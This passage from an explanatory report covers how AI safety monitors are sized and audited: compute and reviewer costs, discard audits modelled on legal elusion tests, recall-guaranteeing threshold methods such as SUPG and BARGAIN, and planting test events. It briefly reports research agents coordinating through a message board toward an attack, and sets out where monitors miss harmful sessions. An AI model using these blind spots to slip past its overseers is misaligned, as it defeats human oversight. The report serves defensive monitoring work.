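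OpenAI estimates that the new monitoring adds about 20% to the inference compute it monitors, meaning the compute used to run models rather than update them. The overhead varies a lot between workloads. The 20% figure covers the monitoring system as a whole, and the opening summary of Astra's system card describes monitoring customers' use only as having a "significant compute cost". If an investigator used as much compute as the agent it checked, and the first screen used almost none, 20% would be enough to investigate one session in five.

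The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* points out that OpenAI did not say what share of its total compute it monitors, so the total increase can't be calculated from the 20% figure. Monitoring would add 10% to the total if that share were half, and 2% if it were a tenth. OpenAI said it would not pass the cost of monitoring its internal research on to customers.

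Reviewers' time may be harder to expand than compute. Suppose that a company monitors a million research runs a month, and about 0.1% of them trigger a false alarm that pages its staff. At half an hour each, those 1,000 false alarms a month, or about 33 a day, would take more than 16 hours of staff time every day. Each one that the staff couldn't resolve in time would pause an experiment. The company would have to raise the threshold for paging someone, and some real events would then get no human attention even though the company monitored every run.

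Privacy is a better reason to limit monitoring of customer sessions than of internal tests. A customer's session may contain private emails or medical records, and each additional check is another chance for someone to see them. The ExploitGym runs were OpenAI's own, so privacy was hardly a reason to leave them out of its monitoring.

A company that can't afford to monitor everything could read a random sample of transcripts from each uncovered workload. Among 20,000 agents, the 1,200 that used the message board would make up 6%, so a random sample of 50 transcripts from the whole period would have had about a 95% chance of including at least one of them. But only about 50 agents had found the board in the first few hours, and a sample of 50 then would have had a 12% chance of including one. Sampling could therefore have revealed the problem, but perhaps too late to stop the attack.

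There is therefore a strong case for screening every run of a company's own tool-using research agents, at least with a check that uses little compute. The company still has to choose which runs get a full check. OpenAI could learn more about how well it chooses by planting test events in these workloads and counting how many its monitors catch.

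## Estimating how many important events the relevance test missed

A company that plants test events knows what its monitor should catch, but it doesn't know this for real traffic and can't work it out from the alerts. In the earlier example of a million sessions, the screen escalated 55,000, of which 95 were harmful. Reviewers would see the same 95 whether the screen had discarded five harmful sessions or 500. Recall would be 95% in the first case and 16% in the second, but reviewers can't tell which is true without opening discarded sessions.

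The company can run a discard audit, in which it gives the full check to a random sample of the discarded sessions. It then scales up the number of harmful sessions in the sample to estimate how many the relevance test missed. Lawyers do the same with documents and call it an elusion test, because it looks for documents that eluded the search.

### Elusion tests in lawsuits

In a US lawsuit, each side may have to search hundreds of thousands of emails and hand over the relevant ones. Search terms or a classifier pick out the documents that lawyers will read. An elusion test then takes a random sample from all the documents that nobody plans to read or hand over, according to *There Is No One Size Fits All Sample Size* from ACEDS, a professional association for people who do this work. *Certifying One-Phase Technology-Assisted Reviews* (Lewis, Yang and Frieder, 2021) defines elusion as the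 share of discarded documents that are relevant.

A screen can have low elusion and still have low recall. Suppose a screen escalates 5.5% of the million sessions at random. It discards about 94.5 of the 100 harmful ones, so its recall is 5.5%. Its elusion is only 0.01% (94.5 of the 945,000 discarded sessions), because only 0.01% of all sessions are harmful.

Favro's *Order Addressing the Parties' Dispute re Elusion Testing and Additional Search Terms* (2023) applies this method in a patent case between the companies Deal Genius and O2COOL. The court had appointed Philip Favro to settle disputes over evidence. Deal Genius had checked a random sample of 2,397 of about 590,000 leftover documents and found two relevant ones, an elusion rate of 0.08%. Favro applied that rate to the leftover pile, which had since grown to 662,502 documents, and estimated that about 530 relevant documents remained.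 With only two relevant documents in the sample, a 95% confidence interval for that estimate would run from about 67 to 2,000.

By the time Favro made this estimate, a new search term had already found 28 more documents, all relevant and none in the sample. Favro concluded that the low elusion rate might be "misleading" and ordered Deal Genius to review the results of another search. The order was sensible, but the 28 documents are weak evidence against the sample, because a properly random sample of that size would miss all of them about 90% of the time. A second search with different terms can find things that a small random sample would almost never include, but it doesn't show how many remain.

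Favro notes that lawyers usually choose a sample large enough for a margin of error of two percentage points, which takes at most about 2,400 documents. *The eDiscovery Medicine Show* (2021) argues that such margins make estimates of recall look far more precise than the samples can support. In the million-session example, two percent of the discarded pile is 18,900 sessions, far more than the five the audit is meant to find.

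An audit of the discarded pile also can't detect harmful sessions that the second check wrongly clears. ACEDS's *The Elusion Illusion and the AI Revolution* warns that sampling only the discarded documents, called an elusion sample, can overestimate recall, and recommends also sampling the documents that reviewers have already judged. In the cascade, the second check wrongly clears 9.5 of the 95 harmful sessions it receives. A company that counted only its 85.5 correct flags and the five harmful sessions that the screen discarded would estimate recall at 94.5%, when the cascade catches 85.5% of harmful sessions.

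### What 10,000 clean audits prove

Suppose the company audits 10,000 of the 945,000 discarded sessions, chosen uniformly at random. If five of the discarded sessions are harmful, the audit has about a 5% chance of finding any. If it finds one, that session counts as 94.5 missed sessions, which would put the screen's estimated recall at about 50%. The estimate of missed sessions is therefore either zero or at least 94.5, although the true number is five.

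Usually the audit finds nothing. If a share p of the discarded sessions were harmful, n audits would all be clean with a probability of about

(1 − p)ⁿ ≈ e^(−pn).

This falls to 5% when pn is about 3, so after n clean audits the company can say with 95% confidence that p is below 3/n. For 10,000 audits, the limit is

3/10,000 × 945,000 ≈ 284 missed sessions.

Based on the audit alone, the screen's recall could then be as low as 95/(95 + 284), or 25%, even though its true recall is 95%. The audit was done correctly, but its sample is too small to distinguish a very good screen from a poor one.

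To show a recall of at least 90%, the company would have to rule out more than about 10.6 missed sessions, which takes

3 × 945,000 / 10.6 ≈ 269,000 clean audits.

(The exact figure is about 225,000, because a sample that large uses up much of the pile.) That is almost five times as many full checks as the escalated sessions needed. The company would probably fail anyway, because a sample of 269,000 has about an 81% chance of including at least one of the five harmful sessions. It would then need an even larger sample to show 90%.

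Spreading the audits over time reduces the daily workload. The number of audits needed depends on how rare the misses are and hardly at all on how many events the screen discarded, so 10,000 audits a day for 27 days are about as informative as 270,000 in one day. But the result is an average over the 27 days, so it could hide a day when the screen failed badly.

The company also has to decide in advance when to stop. Lewis and colleagues show that reviewers can stop too early if they keep checking their estimate and stop the first time it reaches the target. In their example, every document in a large collection is relevant and the goal is to find half. Reviewers stop once they have found half of a random sample set aside at the start. With a sample of ten, they stop on average after finding only about 45% of the collection, because the estimate tends to first reach the target when it happens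 to be too high. A team that lowers a screen's threshold step by step, and rechecks the same audit sample each time, would overestimate its recall in the same way. Lewis and colleagues propose stopping rules that correct for this, usually by requiring reviewers to find slightly more of the sample.

### If the full check is wrong

These calculations assume that the full check is right about every session in the sample. If it recognised only 90% of the missed sessions, the limit of 284 would rise to about 315, which is a fairly harmless error. But the screen and the full check can both miss the same style of request, and then even an audit of the entire pile would not find those sessions.

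False alarms, by contrast, make the estimate too high. A full check that wrongly flags one harmless session in 1,000 would flag about ten in a sample of 10,000 harmless sessions. Scaling up those ten would give an estimate of 945 missed sessions. Someone therefore has to confirm each flagged session before counting it, which is feasible for ten.

The full check may also fail to return an answer. In *Efficient Auditing of Adversarial AI Agent Behavior from Agent Traces* (2026), a language model audited records of agents at work, and its provider's safety filter rejected 16 of 1,215 requests, apparently because of harmful content in the records. The rejections affected 14 unsafe runs and two safe ones. For one record, removing the word "silently" was enough to get an answer. An audit that excluded rejected runs as missing data would mostly exclude unsafe ones, so a person should read those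 records instead.

### Auditing the likeliest misses more often

A uniform audit spends most of its effort on sessions that the screen scored as obviously harmless. If the screen is any good, its misses are more likely to have scores just below the threshold. The company can sample those sessions more heavily, as long as it corrects for this afterwards. If session i had a probability πᵢ of entering the sample, each harmful session found counts as 1/πᵢ:

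estimated misses = Σ 1/πᵢ, summed over the harmful sessions found.

Suppose four of the five missed sessions are among the 45,000 discarded sessions nearest the threshold. If the company audits a random 10,000 of those 45,000, each session has a 10/45 probability of being audited. The audit then finds 4 × 10/45 = 0.89 harmful sessions on average, about 17 times as many as the uniform audit. Each harmful session found counts as 45/10 = 4.5 sessions in the estimate.

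This audit can never find the fifth session, which is among the other 900,000. The correction can't fix this because it requires every session to have some chance of being selected. The company could instead audit 9,000 sessions near the threshold and 1,000 from the rest. If each finding near the threshold counts as five sessions and each finding from the rest counts as 900, the estimate is exactly five on average.

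The table shows how many harmful sessions each audit finds on average, depending on where the five are.

| 10,000 audits | Four near the threshold, one far below | All five far below |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| All near the threshold | 0.89 | 0 |
| 9,000 near the threshold, 1,000 from the rest | 0.80 | 0.006 |

Both weighted audits do worse than the uniform one when the missed events have very low scores, as when the screen confidently scores a request in ethical language as harmless. Weighting uses the screen's scores to find the screen's errors, so it works best on errors just below the threshold, which the company could also have avoided by lowering the threshold slightly.

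Weighting also weakens the conclusion from an audit that finds no misses. If all 10,000 checks in the mixed audit find nothing, the upper limit is 15 missed sessions near the threshold and 3/1,000 × 900,000 = 2,700 among the rest. The uniform audit gave an upper limit of 284 for the whole pile. A weighted audit is therefore better for collecting examples of misses to improve the screen, and a uniform audit is better for setting an upper limit on the number of misses.

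### Choosing a threshold with a recall guarantee

An audit tests a threshold that somebody has already chosen. In *Approximate Selection with Guarantees using Proxies*, Kang, Gan and colleagues (2020) instead start from the recall a user wants and compute a threshold to achieve it. They worked with biologists who had nine months of video of flowering bushes and wanted to find the frames with hummingbirds, which were fewer than one in 1,000.

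Their algorithm, SUPG, needs a stored collection of N records, a screen that gives each record x a score A(x) between 0 and 1, and a full check with a fixed budget of labels. The user also sets a target recall, such as 90%, and an acceptable probability of missing the target, such as 5%. SUPG then works as follows:

1. It runs the screen on every record.
2. It draws a random sample of records, up to the budget, and gives each the full check. The probability of drawing a record is 0.9 × √A(x) / Σ√A + 0.1/N.
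3. Using the correction for unequal probabilities, it finds the highest threshold that reaches the target recall on the sample.
4. It calculates how far the sample could be off by chance, and raises the target accordingly.
5. It picks the highest threshold that reaches the raised target, and returns every record above it, plus any positive records it found in the sample.

The square root in step 2 keeps the sampling from relying too heavily on the screen's scores. A record with a score of 0.64 is eight times as likely to enter the sample through this term as one with a score of 0.01. Without the square root, it would be 64 times as likely. The second term spreads a tenth of the draws evenly over all records, in case the screen is badly wrong.

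Step 4 can raise the target a lot. Suppose a uniform sample of 1,000 sessions contains 100 harmful ones, and 90 of those are above the first threshold. With a 5% probability of failure, the formula in Kang and colleagues raises the target from 90% to 98.7%. The final threshold must therefore be low enough to include 99 of the 100 harmful sessions in the sample, to be confident of including 90% of the harmful sessions in the whole collection.

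Skipping this step is risky. When Kang and colleagues chose thresholds that merely fitted a sample, recall missed its 90% target in up to half of the runs and was sometimes only 20%. According to *Analytical Queries for Unstructured Data* (2025), systems that pick thresholds on a validation set can run 10 to 3,000 times faster than checking everything, but most don't guarantee any level of recall.

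SUPG reduced the cost of finding hummingbirds in a collection of 50,000 photographs from $4,000 to about $80, at eight cents per human label. On two collections of text, it cut costs by factors of about 11 and 23. These figures exclude the cost of further checking the records SUPG returns, which a monitor would have to add because it escalates those records. The guarantee covers only the screen's recall, measured against what the full check would have found.

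#### Small samples and rare events

SUPG's guarantee is proven only as the sample grows without limit. Kang and colleagues found that it held in their tests with more than 100 labels, but Zeighami, Shankar and Parameswaran (2025), in *Cut Costs, Not Accuracy*, found cases where it didn't. They relabelled 100 of the hummingbird photographs as positive, in some tests the 100 with the lowest scores. SUPG then missed its recall target more than 75% of the time, although the user had allowed a 10% failure rate. With their usual budget of 400 labels, only 40 draws would be uniform, and those 40 would have about an 8% chance of including any of the 100 positives among the 50,000 photographs.

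Their own method, BARGAIN, has guarantees that hold for samples of any size. One version decides when a cheap language model can answer in place of an expensive one. It starts with the records on which the cheap model is most confident and compares the two models' answers on a growing random sample of them until a statistical test confirms that the answers agree often enough. Then it lowers the confidence threshold and repeats the test. It stops when further sampling no longer seems worthwhile.

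The table shows the share of expensive checks that each method avoided when the target was 90% agreement. In the first four tasks, GPT-4o-mini was the cheap model and GPT-4o the expensive one.

| Task | Share of positive records | SUPG, adapted | BARGAIN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Game reviews | 23% | 3.2% | 36.7% |
| Court opinions | 59% | 24.4% | 58.6% |
| Film scripts | 22% | 1.5% | 11.1% |
| Wikipedia discussions | 25% | 4.4% | 42.9% |
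| Hummingbird photographs | 0.1% | 84.7% | 99.9% |

The hummingbird result is the least relevant to a monitor, even though harmful sessions are also rare. A model that always answered "no hummingbird" would match the more compute-intensive model 99.9% of the time but find no birds. A monitor for rare events needs a guarantee on recall, which is much harder to get.

Each harmful session in a sample tests whether the threshold is low enough. If the true recall were 90%, the probability that all 29 harmful sessions in a sample scored above the threshold would be 0.9²⁹, or just under 5%. Showing 90% recall with 95% confidence therefore takes at least 29 harmful sessions, even if all of them score above the threshold. If 100 in a million sessions are harmful, a uniform sample would need about 290,000 full checks to find 29.

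Zeighami and colleagues prove that any method that favours high scores when sampling, and guarantees a recall target on every possible collection, must still have low precision when positive records are few. A monitor using such a method would escalate a great deal of harmless traffic. The strict version of BARGAIN returned practically the whole collection of hummingbird photographs.

BARGAIN therefore offers a weaker guarantee, which ignores positive records in any score range where the share of positives falls below a chosen cutoff. With a 2% cutoff, 97.8% of the photographs it returned showed hummingbirds, and it still met its target of 90% recall. This approach often works well for real collections because nearly all their positive records have high scores. In the million-session example, however, only 0.17% of even the escalated sessions are harmful, so a 2% cutoff could exclude most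 of the harmful sessions from the guarantee, along with every attack that the screen confidently misjudged.

### When the traffic changes

A recall guarantee applies only to the collection the sample came from. Kang and colleagues chose thresholds for 95% recall using a full set of labels, which ruled out sampling error, and then applied them to changed data. Recall was 54% on photographs with artificial fog and 89% on street video from a different day. When SUPG drew new labels from the changed data, its average recall was 100% and 96%, respectively.

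Fresh labels solve the problem when the company searches stored logs, because it can label a sample of those same logs first. A monitor that works during the run has to use a threshold set on earlier traffic, so no guarantee covers the session it is checking. Daily audits would keep the threshold closer to current traffic, but an attacker can still try something new between audits.

Even without an attacker, a rule may help on one set of tasks and do harm on another. *Efficient Auditing of Adversarial AI Agent Behavior from Agent Traces* includes a rule that flags a run when small suspicions add up. The rule added two correct detections and five false alarms on the validation tasks, but eight correct detections and one false alarm on the test tasks.

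### Planting test events

The other way to measure recall is to put known harmful events into the traffic and count how many the monitor catches. This works even when real harmful sessions are scarce. If the screen escalates all of 29 planted sessions, the company has shown with 95% confidence that recall on events of that kind is above 90%. A discard audit would need hundreds of thousands of full checks to show the same thing. If the screen escalates 95 of 100 planted sessions, the 95% confidence interval for recall is about 89% to 98%.

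Planted events can also test every stage after the relevance test, whereas an audit of discarded sessions checks only the relevance test itself. If the planted events look real to everyone except the people who planted them, they show whether the second check flags them, whether an alert reaches the staff and whether anyone stops the agent.

Planted events are limited to what testers already have in mind, and the designers of a screen have usually trained it on the same ideas. One of the probes described earlier caught most short cyberattack requests but few of those in long prompts, so planting only short ones would have made it look reliable. Copying real incidents is better than inventing them, but it only covers attacks that somebody has noticed. Before deployment there may be no real examples to copy, and *Attack Policy Selection can Mislead Monitor Evaluators* (2026) examines how much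 a monitor's measured miss rate then depends on how testers generate their attacks.

Suppose that 80 of the 100 harmful sessions each day resemble the planted ones, and the screen escalates 95% of them. The other 20 are of a kind nobody thought of, and it escalates only 10% of those. Recall estimated from the planted events would be 95%, but true recall would be 78%. The screen would discard 22 harmful sessions a day, and an audit of 10,000 discarded sessions would have about a 21% chance of finding at least one. If the full check recognised the harmful sessions it was given, daily audits over 30 days of similar traffic would find about seven, compared with one or two if recall were 95%. Most would be of the unfamiliar kind, and the company could use them as models for its next planted events.
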